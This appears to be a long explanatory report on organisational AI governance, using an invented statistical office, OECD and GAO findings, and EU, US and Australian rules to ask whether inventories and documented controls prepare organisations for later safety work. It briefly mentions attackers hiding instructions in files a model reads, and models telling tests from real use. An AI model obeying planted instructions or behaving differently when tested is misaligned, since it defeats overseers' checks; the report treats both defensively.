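# Organisational AI governance: whether inventories, risk assessments and documented controls prepare an organisation for later safety work

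## What is organisational AI governance, and what is it supposed to make possible?

Organisational AI governance is the set of roles, rules and records through which an organisation decides which artificial intelligence (AI) systems it uses, what it uses them for, and who is responsible for the results. The term covers organisations that use AI as well as the companies that build it. A tax authority or hospital that never trains a model still has to know which systems its staff are using and what to do when the output is wrong. Most of the work is administrative. Staff keep a list of systems, fill in risk assessments, document safeguards and attend training. Organisations often start only because a law or government directive requires it, and people disagree about whether the work makes organisations better at handling harder safety and security problems later.

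The basic unit of AI governance is the AI use, which is one AI system put to one purpose (US rules say "use case"). If a hospital's press office and its doctors use the same chat assistant, one to draft announcements and the other to summarise patient files, the hospital has two AI uses. They are counted separately because a mistake in a patient summary does a different kind of harm from a mistake in an announcement.

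A national statistical office is a public body that produces official statistics, such as the unemployment rate, usually from confidential records about people and firms. Suppose one with 800 staff uses AI in four ways. Its statisticians trained a model that assigns occupation codes to people's survey descriptions of their jobs, such as "I mind the till at a bakery". Its personnel department bought a tool that screens job applications. Staff who handle confidential records have a chat assistant. Its programmers work with a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and access rights. This agent has write access to the production programs that compute the published figures, so it can change them.

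### The four tasks

The work starts with an inventory, the organisation's working list of its AI uses. For each use, the list records at least its purpose, the system behind it and its owner. The owner is the named person who is responsible for the use and has the authority to change or stop it. Our office's inventory would have four lines, plus a line for anything discovered that staff had adopted without telling anyone.

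Next, someone assesses the risk of each use by asking what could go wrong, who would be harmed and how badly. The answers determine how much further work the use gets. A wrong occupation code puts one person in the wrong cell of a table. A bad edit by the coding agent could change the published inflation rate, so the agent deserves more of the office's time.

The third task is to document controls and test them. A control is a specific safeguard that prevents, detects or corrects a named failure. For the occupation model, a control might be that a clerk reviews every answer the model is unsure about. Someone can write this down in an afternoon, but testing it requires pulling last month's uncertain answers and counting how many a clerk reviewed. That count is operating evidence, which is proof that people carried out a control and that it worked over a period.

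Finally, the organisation trains its staff. The clerk has to learn what a typical model error looks like, and staff who use the chat assistant have to learn which records they may paste into it.

Each task depends on the one before it. An organisation cannot assess an AI use it has not listed. Without an assessment, controls have no identified failure to address, and without controls, trainers can offer only general advice. Later tasks can also inform earlier ones, as when a trained employee reports a tool missing from the inventory or a failed test leads to a higher risk rating.

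Governments have spread their effort in roughly the reverse order. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. Of these, 35 use AI in at least one area of government, and 32 have training programmes for it. Only 14 require a risk assessment before deployment, 12 have internal review committees and 11 audit systems after deployment. Australia, Canada and Estonia have a mandatory central list of government AI uses, and another ten countries have an optional one. Training is probably more common because a government can offer a general course without knowing anything about its own AI systems.

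The survey answers behind these figures describe 2023 and 2024, and Germany and the United States did not take part. The question about inventories covered only central ones, so a single ministry may keep a good inventory in a country that scores zero. A country counts as having training if it has any programme. Even so, the gap between using AI and checking it is wide, and the OECD reports the same pattern among the bodies that oversee AI in government. Writing guidance is their most common activity, while auditing and enforcement are much rarer.

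### The rules and standards

Three sets of binding rules and two voluntary standards drive most of the programmes discussed here.

The EU AI Act applies to both companies and public bodies. It covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name; a deployer uses it. Our office would be the provider of its occupation model and the deployer of the recruitment tool. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Transparency duties have applied since August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). The heaviest duties, which apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, will begin in December 2027 at the earliest, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act puts no general duty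 on deployers to keep an inventory, but they need one to tell which of their systems are high-risk.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum numbered M-25-21, has bound US federal executive agencies, including independent regulators, since April 2025. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. Agencies must appoint a Chief AI Officer, inventory their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the inventory. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies need not compile one, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. Extra safeguards apply to high-impact uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. An agency must stop a high-impact use that lacks these safeguards unless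 it has granted a waiver. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so enforcement rests with OMB and the agencies themselves.

The EU and the US government classify AI uses differently. AI for employment is on the EU's high-risk list, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, the federal personnel agency told other agencies in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the class that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The same recruitment tool could therefore need extensive documentation in the EU but much less in a US federal agency.

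Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, version 2.0, took effect on 15 December 2025. It binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, roughly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government, but exempts defence and intelligence bodies (Digital Transformation Agency, *Implementation*, 2025). The first of its new duties, to have a strategic position on AI, began in June 2026, but the rest fall due only this month, December 2026 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Agencies now need an owner for each AI use within the policy's scope and an internal register of those uses (Digital Transformation Agency, *Strategy and oversight*), as well as mandatory training for all staff and a process for AI incidents (Digital Transformation Agency, *Preparedness and operations*). They must send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six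 months, but the public may never see it, because the *Standard for AI transparency statements* (Digital Transformation Agency) requires them to publish only a general statement, which can leave out individual uses.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary guidance, though an organisation may adopt it as a template for its own policy.

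ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. It is also voluntary, but an organisation can pay an independent auditor to certify its compliance, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of a contract. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management initiatives among developers of the most capable models remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

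### The claim and two doubts

The case for these programmes goes beyond compliance. The OECD argues that central lists of AI uses help governments oversee systems, spot duplication, monitor risks and learn as organisations. A stronger argument is that these programmes also prepare an organisation for safety work that nobody has planned yet.

Suppose a supplier announces that attackers can take over its model by hiding instructions in the files it reads. The statistical office has to find out which of its AI tools run on that model. The coding agent and the chat assistant might, and the vendor of the recruitment tool may have built on it without saying so. The office then has to reach somebody who can switch each one off. With a good inventory this takes minutes, whereas otherwise somebody has to write to 800 people and wait for replies. The inventory is just as useful here even if the office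 drew it up to satisfy an auditor.

Slower work has the same needs. Before a security team can narrow an agent's access rights or monitor what it does, the team needs to know that the agent exists, who can approve the change and how the agent behaved in its last test. Organisations that use AI can also expect to do more of this work, because they will encounter the failures that developers' tests miss. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, in part because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

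In its strongest form, the claim is that going through a compliance programme, even reluctantly, lets an organisation do later safety work sooner and better than it otherwise could. The fact that compliant organisations are also competent is weak evidence for this, because well-run organisations tend to comply early and would probably cope well with an emergency anyway.

An organisation may produce every record on time without changing how it works. A clerk who is supposed to review uncertain occupation codes may approve them all in a batch, and the records will show no problem. Researchers who study regulation call this symbolic compliance. The OECD warns that safeguards in government AI programmes might remain "symbolic rather than operational" without audits and formal decision paths. It adds that review committees matter only if they can make or enforce decisions, and that badly designed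 audits create false confidence. The OECD is describing what could happen, since its survey counted which countries have safeguards and did not measure whether anyone follows them.

The other doubt concerns effort. The few people in an organisation who understand its AI systems also fill in the forms, which leaves them less time to test those systems. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, EU lawmakers describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and blame delays in producing technical standards and establishing national authorities. They also softened the training duty, partly because of its cost to smaller firms. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. In the United States, OMB tells agencies to reuse existing processes to avoid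 extra bureaucracy.

None of this establishes that the paperwork displaces safety work. It does so only if the people filling in the forms would otherwise have spent those hours on safety. That is quite likely in an office with two machine-learning specialists who already test their models every month. Where nobody was testing anything, the forms displace some other kind of work, and filling them in may be the first time anyone asks what the system does.

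### Five tests of capability

To settle the matter, one has to check what an organisation can do when asked, rather than rely on its records. An outsider, such as an auditor or a colleague from another statistical office, could do this with five requests and would need little technical knowledge to judge the replies.

| Test | Request to the invented office | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Name every use of a given model | List all AI uses that run on this model, including those inside bought software | Another use turns up after the office has answered |
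| Name each owner | Say who answers for each use and can stop it | The person has left, or must ask someone else for permission |
| Stop a use | Switch off the coding agent today | The agent's access still works, or the office cannot produce its figures without it |
| Produce the last test result | Show the latest test of the occupation model, with date, data and error rate | The office has only a description of how it would test, or a result for an older version |
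| Detect and recover from a failure | Find and repair a batch of wrong occupation codes that the outsider has planted in a copy of the survey data | Nobody notices, or nobody can restore the correct codes |

A working day is a reasonable limit for the first four requests. The limit for the planted error depends on the publication calendar, since the office has to catch the mistake before it publishes the figures.

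An organisation can meet its formal duties and still leave the people responsible for its AI uses without the information or authority to act on a problem. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* sets the minimum content of an Australian register, including the owner's name and email address, the risk ratings and the date of the last impact assessment. It requires the name of the underlying product only where applicable, and it has no field for the model or its version. The register also covers only uses within the policy's scope. An agency could fill in every required field and still not know which of its uses run on a given model, unless it had added its own column for this, which the standard allows. The standard also requires owners to assess and monitor their uses, but it doesn't state that they must have the power to stop them.

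Good records help a lot with naming uses and owners and finding the last test result. They help less with the other two requests, because a shutdown plan can be complete but still wrong. For example, the programmers may rely on the coding agent for a monthly repair that no one else remembers how to do. The office will learn this only when it switches the agent off, which it should ideally do in a week when it has nothing to publish.

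## What do statistical offices use AI for, and what safeguards did they already have?

Statistical offices use much of their AI for work that clerks used to do by hand. People describe their jobs, purchases and businesses in their own words, and the office has to assign each answer a code from a standard list, such as ISCO for occupations, COICOP for household spending or NACE for industries. *WP10 From text to code* describes a group of nine countries working together to automate this coding. They often have too few coded examples to train a model, and the lists change, so a model trained on the old industry codes has to be retrained on the new ones. The group is part of AIML4OS, a four-year project on AI in official statistics. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, funds the project, and 230 people from 16 countries take part, according to the CSO, the Irish statistical office, which coordinates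 it.

Offices also use models to classify satellite images. Statistics Canada measured the country's total greenhouse area this way for its 2021 Census of Agriculture. It has also used satellite data to identify crops and predict yields, partly to ask farmers fewer questions. AIML4OS has a team for land cover and crop types, and two more for data editing, which means finding and correcting implausible values and filling in missing ones.

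Generative AI, which produces text or program code, came later and spread quickly. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 37 national and four international organisations by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Of the organisations surveyed, 71% were using or trying AI for programming, 46% for processing data and 46% for writing texts such as press releases. More than a third used generative AI for office chores such as drafting emails. Most had no policy on generative AI yet. The figures include experiments, but they are two years old and so probably understate current use.

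The public mostly encounters this technology as chat and search. The UK's Office for National Statistics built StatsChat, a language-model search tool for its website. Statistics Canada designed its 2026 census chatbot to give only answers that its experts had written and reviewed, which makes it less flexible but prevents it from inventing a population figure.

### From a survey answer to a published figure

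In our invented office, a woman tells an interviewer, "I mind the till at a bakery". The interviewer types this in, and a program removes her name before passing the text to the occupation model. The model was trained on answers that clerks coded in earlier years. It scores every occupation on the list and gives cashier the highest score, 0.71 out of 1. The office automatically accepts only codes that score above 0.80, so this answer goes to a clerk. He reads the rest of her questionnaire, sees that she spends most of the day serving and advising customers, and changes the code to shop sales assistant.

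Her answer then goes through the same steps as everyone else's. An editing program looks for implausible combinations, such as a surgeon aged 17. Statisticians give each respondent a weight, which is the number of people in the population that the respondent represents (the woman may represent 400). They add up the weights of all the shop sales assistants in the survey to estimate how many the country has. They hide any table cell that counts so few people that a reader could identify one of them. Finally, the office publishes the table with a report on its quality.

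The total for an occupation can be right even when many of the individual codes are wrong. Suppose a sample contains 500 cashiers and 500 shop sales assistants. A model that mistakes 50 cashiers for sales assistants and 50 sales assistants for cashiers is only 90% accurate, but both its totals are correct. A second model that makes only the first mistake is 95% accurate, so an office that tracks only accuracy would prefer it, even though it counts 10% too few cashiers.

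The clerk sees only the uncertain answers, so he will not catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. To find them, the office has to draw a random sample of the answers it accepted automatically and have somebody code them again without seeing the model's choice.

### How ready the offices are

Keeping such a model running for years takes different skills from building it. Someone has to notice when accuracy drops, retrain the model and keep track of versions. Most offices say they are weak at this.

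The evidence is a 2025 survey by AIML4OS, *WP4 Survey 1 Results*, which covers 29 institutions from 28 countries, nearly all of them European. Of the 26 institutions that use machine learning, 10 have rules, guidelines or standards specifically for it and another 10 are discussing some. Twenty-three say they need to improve at deploying and operating models, and only one reported any capability in model governance. Unclear ownership and responsibilities limit the use of machine learning in 18 institutions, though only slightly in nine of them.

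The median institution has ten data scientists, so the worry about paperwork displacing technical work is a realistic one here.

The survey answers are respondents' impressions, and about half came from managers. AIML4OS suspects that some respondents reported their own knowledge instead of their institution's. The few software engineers who answered did not report that their institutions had skills in inferential statistics, although statistical offices need them. The questions covered machine learning in general, so the results provide little evidence about chat assistants. A second survey will gather information on individual projects, to be published as a shared knowledge base, according to AIML4OS's *Work Package 4*.

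Data privacy was an exception to the general weakness, as many institutions said they already invested enough in it. AIML4OS says this probably reflects the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is weak support for the idea that legal duties build lasting capability, because respondents were judging their own investment and statistical offices were guarding confidential records long before the GDPR.

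### Safeguards older than AI rules

Statistical offices have had reason to document their work because they can often compel people and firms to answer their questions, and because governments base decisions on the results. *The Future of National Statistical Organisations* (Rahman, 2025) describes how countries wrote statistical laws, agreed on common classifications and set up quality frameworks, which now support self-assessments and peer reviews.

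Confidentiality law is the strictest of these safeguards. Australia's Census and Statistics Act dates from 1905. Germany's Federal Statistics Act requires offices to delete names and addresses as early as possible and forbids attempts to re-identify people.

Many offices also describe their production in standard stages. UNECE's Generic Statistical Business Process Model has eight phases, from specifying what users need to evaluating the finished product. Coding and editing belong to the fifth phase, "process". An office that documents its surveys this way can look up which published figures depend on its occupation model.

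Statistical offices also do three kinds of quality work. Quality reports show users how accurate and timely a figure is. Metadata record where the data came from and what each variable means. In a methodological review, experts from outside the team examine a method before the office relies on it.

| Older safeguard | Help with AI governance | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality law | Staff may not disclose records through any tool | The office may not know what a supplier stores |
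| Documented production stages | The office can trace which figures depend on a model | Tools outside production, such as the recruitment tool, do not appear |
| Quality reports | Error rates already have a place to go | A report on the final figure can miss errors in one model |
| Metadata | Sources and definitions are already on file | There may be no field for the model's version or supplier |
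| Methodological review | Outside experts test the method before use | A supplier can change its model after the review |

Our office could fill in most of the inventory entry for the occupation model from papers it already has. They cover the model's purpose, data and method, probably include a test result, and name the head of the survey, who is the natural person to list as its owner. The office would have much less on file about the chat assistant, which came through the IT department as ordinary software, and the recruitment tool, which the personnel department chose.

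### Whether the old rules are enough

A study by Germany's Federal Statistical Office, *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks* (Dumpert, 2025), concludes that official statistics does not need a separate ethical framework for machine learning. Dumpert and his colleagues collected the goals in existing frameworks, such as fairness and transparency, and treated the opposite of each as a risk. They sorted these risks into six groups and looked for a law or quality standard that already dealt with each group.

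Existing rules already covered five of the six risks. European quality standards require accurate results, which covers the risk of incorrect statistics. They also require an office to represent all relevant subgroups correctly, which covers the risk that a model amplifies bias. Dumpert points to a 1983 ruling on the census by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which forbids linking records into profiles of individuals. Confidentiality law prohibits leaks of sensitive data. An office can't shift responsibility to an algorithm, because the law treats every action as the office's own, whatever software it uses. The sixth risk, environmental damage, had no clear rules.

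Dumpert treats a risk as addressed once a rule forbids the bad outcome, but a law against leaks does not reveal when a leak has happened. He says his conclusion holds only as long as the rules are "strictly implemented", and the paper does not examine how well offices implement them.

Some of the quality rules he relies on are also recent. Saidani and Dumpert had argued in *Quality dimensions of machine learning in official statistics* that existing quality frameworks "cannot be applied without further specification" to machine learning. They proposed judging a model on accuracy, robustness, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. These six dimensions, and guidelines for applying them, have since become binding in German official statistics. So the existing rules are sufficient in Germany partly because statisticians had already adapted them to machine learning.

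Dumpert's argument covers only work on the data in statistical production. He excludes general administration and generative tools that summarise, draft or translate text, so his argument does not cover our office's chat assistant or recruitment tool. Extending it to them gives mixed results.

Existing legal duties still apply when an office uses AI tools bought from a supplier. An employee who pastes a confidential record into a chat assistant is subject to the same law as one who emails it, and the office cannot blame the supplier for a wrong figure that the office published. But the office can no longer check its own compliance, because it has to rely on the contract and the supplier's disclosures to know where the pasted text went.

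The quality part carries over less well. Saidani and Dumpert define reproducibility as getting identical results from the same data, algorithm and computing environment, and offices achieve it by archiving all three. Our office can't archive a model that runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier may withdraw it. It also can't judge the quality of training data it has never seen. It can still test the assistant with its own questions and repeat the tests after every update. It could also keep a fixed version by running an openly available model on its own machines. Choi and colleagues found offices choosing self-hosted systems, mainly to keep confidential information in-house.

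The old rules are hardest to apply to the recruitment tool, because the statistical quality standards were never meant for it. Wrong occupation codes can cancel out in a total, but wrongly accepting one applicant does nothing for another who was rejected. The office would need to rely on employment law, data protection law and the AI rules themselves.

European statisticians seem to agree that the existing standards need additions. *Towards a Dynamic Quality Framework* (Museux, 2026), written for Eurostat, says that the European Statistics Code of Practice remains a stable guide but needs interpretation and "targeted extensions" for AI. AIML4OS is drafting a framework that would cover statistical models, machine learning and generative AI. In the spring, AIML4OS forecast in its *Newsletter #6* that most of the framework would be in place by the end of 2026, with worked examples to follow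 in the first half of 2027. Until then, offices with no rules of their own have to adapt standards written for other methods.

### Frameworks written for statistical offices

UNECE has published a framework for responsible AI in official statistics. According to UNECE's summary, which The Living Library reposted, the framework covers principles such as fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, with guidelines and examples for each. Like the German analysis, the framework addresses the production of statistics, so it fits our occupation model better than it fits the recruitment tool.

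Statistics Canada's framework is more concrete. Development began in 2020, according to Molladavoudi (2025) in *Responsible AI*. The agency's published guidelines group requirements under respect for people, respect for data, sound methods and sound application. Many are easy to verify. For example, each machine-learning process must have someone accountable for it from development through production. The team must set test data aside early and not use them until the final evaluation. It must also keep the code, software versions and exact input data together, so that a colleague can regenerate every result by running a single master script.

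*Responsible use of machine learning at Statistics Canada* (Bosa and Beaucage, 2021) explains how the agency applies these guidelines. First, the team that built the model fills in a checklist. Two groups that had no part in the work then review the answers and the documentation. The data ethics secretariat looks at people and data, and data scientists look at methods. Finally, the team presents the project to a scientific committee, which recommends whether to use the model in production.

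This procedure would help a lot with two of the five requests in the first section, since each process has an accountable person and a test on file. It would help less with shutting a system down, because the guidelines call for a plan to monitor and maintain the software but not for a way to produce the figures without it. Bosa and Beaucage also do not say how many projects the reviewers rejected or changed, which would be the best sign that the review is more than a formality.

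Statistics Canada built its framework without an AI rule requiring it to. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. Bosa and Beaucage explain that the agency had not yet had to follow it, because its models produced statistics and made no decisions about people or firms. The framework therefore shows that a statistical office can develop serious controls voluntarily, but not whether an office that acts only when compelled would develop the same ones.

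*Navigating Responsible AI* (Sarakinos, 2024) presents a draft scheme that sorts Statistics Canada's AI into four types. Systems for statistical production get checks on data quality, method and responsible AI. For productivity tools and purchased software, the draft lists only the standard software life cycle and IT integration checks. This is understandable, since an office cannot peer-review a model it cannot inspect. But it would probably leave our office's chat assistant and coding agent with the lightest checks, even though both are riskier than ordinary office software. Statistics Canada set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2024, and Sarakinos includes an AI registry among its products. The registry could at least put purchased tools and models built in-house on the same list.

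### The Australian Bureau of Statistics

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) must follow a government-wide AI policy. In its *AI transparency statement* (July 2026), the bureau reports that it has appointed an accountable official, who is responsible for implementing the policy, and a chief AI officer, who leads the adoption of AI. Staff who use AI must complete training and agree to follow the bureau's directives on acceptable use.

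Some of these arrangements are new. ANU Cybernetics' *Australian Bureau of Statistics*, a page that tracks changes to the bureau's statement, preserves the version from July 2025. That version mentions the accountable official and training in AI fundamentals, but does not mention a chief AI officer, compulsory training or acceptable-use directives. The chief AI officer came with a government-wide plan for AI in the public service, so an outside demand changed the bureau's organisation, though perhaps only its job titles.

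The ABS used the same passage on monitoring in both years, saying that it "will monitor" its AI by capturing performance metrics, investigating anomalies that users report and reviewing systems periodically. Neither version gives any metrics, though the bureau may well have collected some in the meantime.

The statement lists three kinds of AI use: applying standard classifications to data, a census chatbot, and help with written content such as summaries and meeting notes. It does not give the number of uses, the models or suppliers behind them, the owner of each use or any error rate. Choi and colleagues describe another project, in which the ABS used language models to draft category descriptions for an update of the national occupation classification and human experts reviewed the drafts. This may have saved more than 1,600 hours of work. The statement doesn't name the project, though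 the line about written content could cover it, but the ABS did disclose the use of AI when it released the draft classification for comment.

The statement also says that, apart from the chatbot, the public "will not be impacted by our use of AI". This is true only of direct effects, because the codes a model assigns are used to produce published figures, and governments and firms act on those figures.

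The Australian transparency standard allows all these omissions, and the ABS's internal register should contain some of the missing information. The ABS could be very well prepared, but an outsider with only its public statement could not answer any of the five requests from the first section.

### Strong technique, weak oversight

An office can also be technically strong without knowing clearly what data it holds. *The AI-Powered Foundation for Data Governance to Strengthen Statistics Department* (2026) describes how the Central Bank of Malta's statistics department assessed its own handling of data. The department did comparatively well on systems, data management and data protection, but worse at knowing what data it held, setting a direction for them and taking responsibility for them.

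The assessment covered one department's data, not its AI uses. Still, the weak areas it found are the ones that an inventory with named owners is supposed to fix, and the AIML4OS survey found ownership problems across many more institutions. These gaps also affect AI use, because nobody can tell an employee whether a table may go into a chat assistant without knowing what it contains or who is responsible for it.

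The department responded with a central data inventory and catalogue, repeated use of the maturity assessment, a data strategy and a governance framework. It used a language model on its own machines to draft descriptions of its tables from technical metadata, such as column names, but the metadata alone did not provide enough information. In the revised approach, the model gets more information about the subject and can leave an ambiguous table undescribed, and an expert must check every description. Extending the programme to the whole bank will require cooperation between departments and a sponsor in senior management.

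## How does an organisation find out which AI systems it runs?

Few organisations start with a full list of their AI uses, because nobody ever had to approve them all. Our invented statistical office has documented its occupation model, but some of its 800 staff may be using tools their managers have never heard of. The office therefore has to decide what counts as AI and what counts as one entry in the list, and then search.

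### What counts

Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, think the definition of AI keeps changing, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. US government documents have used several definitions. Federal agencies now use a very broad one from a defence law for the 2019 fiscal year. It covers any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, and any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The EU AI Act's definition depends on whether a system infers from its input how to produce an output, which excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote.

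Our office's editing program, which flags implausible records such as a surgeon aged 17, follows rules that statisticians wrote, so it is not AI under the EU definition. A program that fills in missing incomes with a fitted regression is harder to classify, and a committee could argue about it for months. It is quicker to list the doubtful cases and add a column for which legal definitions each one meets. An unnecessary entry takes a few minutes a year to maintain, but the office may not discover a missing one until something has gone wrong.

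Deciding what counts as one entry causes more trouble, and GAO and the IRS disagreed about it twice. The IRS had built a model to help choose tax returns to audit for research purposes. Two other business units then started using it to pick taxpayers for audits based on the risk of non-compliance. The IRS recorded all these uses as one entry because their goals were similar. GAO thought each unit's use needed its own entry, since the uses affect different taxpayers, started at different times and may carry different risks. They also disagreed about two tools for programmers, one that translates code between programming languages and a chatbot that answers questions about code. The IRS listed them together as parts of one workflow, but GAO thought they needed separate entries because each works independently and does a different job.

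GAO has a much stronger case on the audits, because a mistake in the other two units can lead auditors to pursue the wrong taxpayer, while a mistake in the research sample spoils a study. The case is less clear for the programming tools, since the same people use both and nobody outside the IRS would notice the difference.

Our office can add a new entry to the inventory whenever the people affected, the owner or the way of switching the system off would be different. If the labour ministry asks to use the occupation model on job advertisements, for example, that use needs its own entry. Applying this rule strictly to the chat assistant would create too many entries, because 800 people may use it for hundreds of small jobs. One entry for general drafting is enough, with separate entries for any job that feeds into a published figure, affects a decision about a person or involves confidential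 records. Two organisations with identical software can therefore have inventories of very different lengths, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI an organisation uses.

### Where to look

Most of the searching comes down to four sources.

| Source | Good for | Blind to |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Tools people know they use, and what they use them for | Features people do not recognise as AI, and tools they would rather not admit to |
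| Purchasing records | Anything with its own contract or invoice | Free tools, and AI added to a product the office already has |
| Software lists | Programs on office computers | Web services, and AI features inside a listed program |
| Network logs | Connections from office computers to known AI services | The purpose of the use, private phones, and models on the office's own servers |

All four methods can miss AI inside ordinary office software. Suppose a supplier adds a document-summarising button to a word processor the office already has. The office buys nothing, so its purchasing records stay the same, and the software list shows the same product name. The button's traffic may go to the same servers as the rest of the program's traffic. Staff who use the button think of it as part of the word processor and leave it out of the survey. To find such features, IT staff have to read the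 suppliers' release notes and check the administrator settings for each product on the software list, then do so again after major updates.

Tools that staff adopt on their own are also hard to find, because they may never have gone through IT approval. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces data protection law inside the EU's own institutions and now also supervises their AI under the AI Act. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes staff in those institutions using tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini for work, in some cases without authorisation. The EDPS treats this as a form of "shadow IT", technology used at work without the IT department's approval, and wants institutions to include it in their risk assessments.

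The report does not give a figure for how common the practice is, and an institution would struggle to find out, because an employee who has pasted text into a forbidden assistant has good reason to deny it. A survey will get better answers if the office promises not to punish anything that staff report before a certain date. It also helps to ask about tasks instead of technology, because staff who are asked "What do you use to write up minutes?" will mention tools that they would leave out if asked "Do you use AI?"

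An inventory can miss even AI that the organisation has contracted for. GAO found that the IRS inventory left out several AI-enabled tools that, according to officials, the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases. Under IRS policy, the owner of an AI use submits it to the inventory as soon as the agency initiates it, which generally means that a manager has formally approved resources for it. This rule suits projects like our occupation model better than bought services, because an investigator who orders a tool with AI inside may not think of it as starting an AI project. A review of the contracts would probably have found these tools. A free chatbot never goes through formal approval, so under such a rule it will stay an unrecorded use, meaning one that exists but is missing from the inventory.

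### What to write down

A record for the occupation model might look like this. The details are invented, like the office.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Proposes occupation codes for answers in the labour force survey |
| Status | In production since March 2024 |
| Owner | Ines Brandt, head of the labour force survey, who can stop the model without asking anyone; deputy Tomas Vig |
| Model and version | Occupation coder 3.2, trained in January 2026 on top of an openly available text model, release 2.1 |
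| Supplier | Own staff; the developer of the text model offers no support |
| Where it runs | Office servers with no internet connection |
| Data | Job descriptions without names; for training, answers that clerks coded from 2020 to 2025 |
| Access rights | Reads the table of new answers and writes to the table of proposed codes; cannot change published figures |
| Processes that depend on it | Quarterly employment by occupation; annual earnings by occupation |
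| Without it | Clerks code everything by hand in nine working days; last tried in May 2026 |
| Last test | 14 October 2026: clerks recoded 1,500 automatically accepted answers without seeing the model's choice and disagreed with 87 (5.8%) |
| Last update | 2 November 2026, after a change of deputy |

The office thinks of the occupation coder as its own work, so it can easily forget the text model underneath. If researchers find a flaw in release 2.1 of that model, the coder may have it too, and only this line shows that the coder uses that release.

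For the recruitment tool, the same line might read "unknown, asked the supplier on 3 November". This is much better than a blank, which could mean that the tool contains no outside model, that the supplier refused to answer or that nobody asked. For the coding agent, the access rights matter most.

Records in real inventories are often less complete than this. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries of the IRS's June 2025 inventory. More than a quarter of the AI uses had no stated benefit. Nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development listed, so a reader could not tell whether the AI was paused, in development or in operation. At least a tenth did not list every business unit involved, sometimes omitting the unit that had helped build the system.

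Part of the problem was that the inventory form had a single field for purpose and expected benefits, so people could easily describe the purpose and consider the field complete. OMB, which sets the questions for federal agencies, has since split the field in two, and IRS officials expect this to solve the problem.

The IRS also deliberately accepted incomplete entries. Its AI governance team told GAO that it preferred an entry with only a name, some contacts and a business unit to no entry. This is a sensible first step, since anyone with a question at least knows whom to call. But the team also considered such entries enough to comply with OMB's requirements on time, which is a much lower standard than knowing which model a tool runs on or what data it reads.

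Naming an owner also takes more than filling in a field. The IRS cancelled the contract for one of its translation tools, and the officials responsible for the tool told GAO that nobody had consulted them, so the power to stop it evidently lay with someone else. In *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, the EDPS identifies another difficulty with what it calls "hybrid" systems, where an EU body runs the system and member states supply the inputs. No one person can answer for the whole of such a system. The practical solution is to name an owner on each side and record which of them can switch it off.

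### Keeping the list up to date

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. A record needs an update when the AI gets a new purpose, model version or supplier, when it gains access to new data or systems, when its owner leaves, after a serious error, and when the organisation retires it. IRS policy requires an update at least once a year and whenever a change, such as a new purpose or a move into operation, makes the record inaccurate.

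Such a rule can fail because the people who run the system have to remember it while they are busy making the change. An office can make this more reliable by tying each inventory update to something that happens anyway. The finance department can ask for the inventory number before it renews a software contract, and the personnel department can check whether a departing employee owns any AI uses. The second check would have been useful at the IRS, where the staff cuts of 2025 cost one group alone 63 employees who had been working on AI full-time or part-time. Changes made by suppliers are the hardest to catch, because a supplier can change the model behind a web service without sending anyone an invoice or a notice. The office has to ask suppliers about such changes or write a duty to notify into the contract.

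Errors in an inventory can also disrupt work that relies on it. In autumn 2024, the IRS used the deployment dates in its inventory to decide which uses of AI to review first, ahead of a deadline from OMB. Some of the dates were wrong, so the agency risked missing the deadline. GAO noticed the errors, and the IRS corrected them in time to put the right reviews first.

The IRS's experience suggests that a reporting duty can prompt real checking, but that the skill may not last when staff leave. The agency's inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025, while the law required agencies to keep and publish such lists. Some of that growth is new AI, since 77 of the 126 were still in development, but GAO does not say how much came from better searching. The IRS checked its entries when an OMB deadline was close. In 2024 it also began fuller quality reviews, in which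 the team met owners to make sure it understood each use, but it suspended them in early 2025 when the team lost staff. The IRS has agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including a complete quality check for inventory entries.

### Estimating what the search missed

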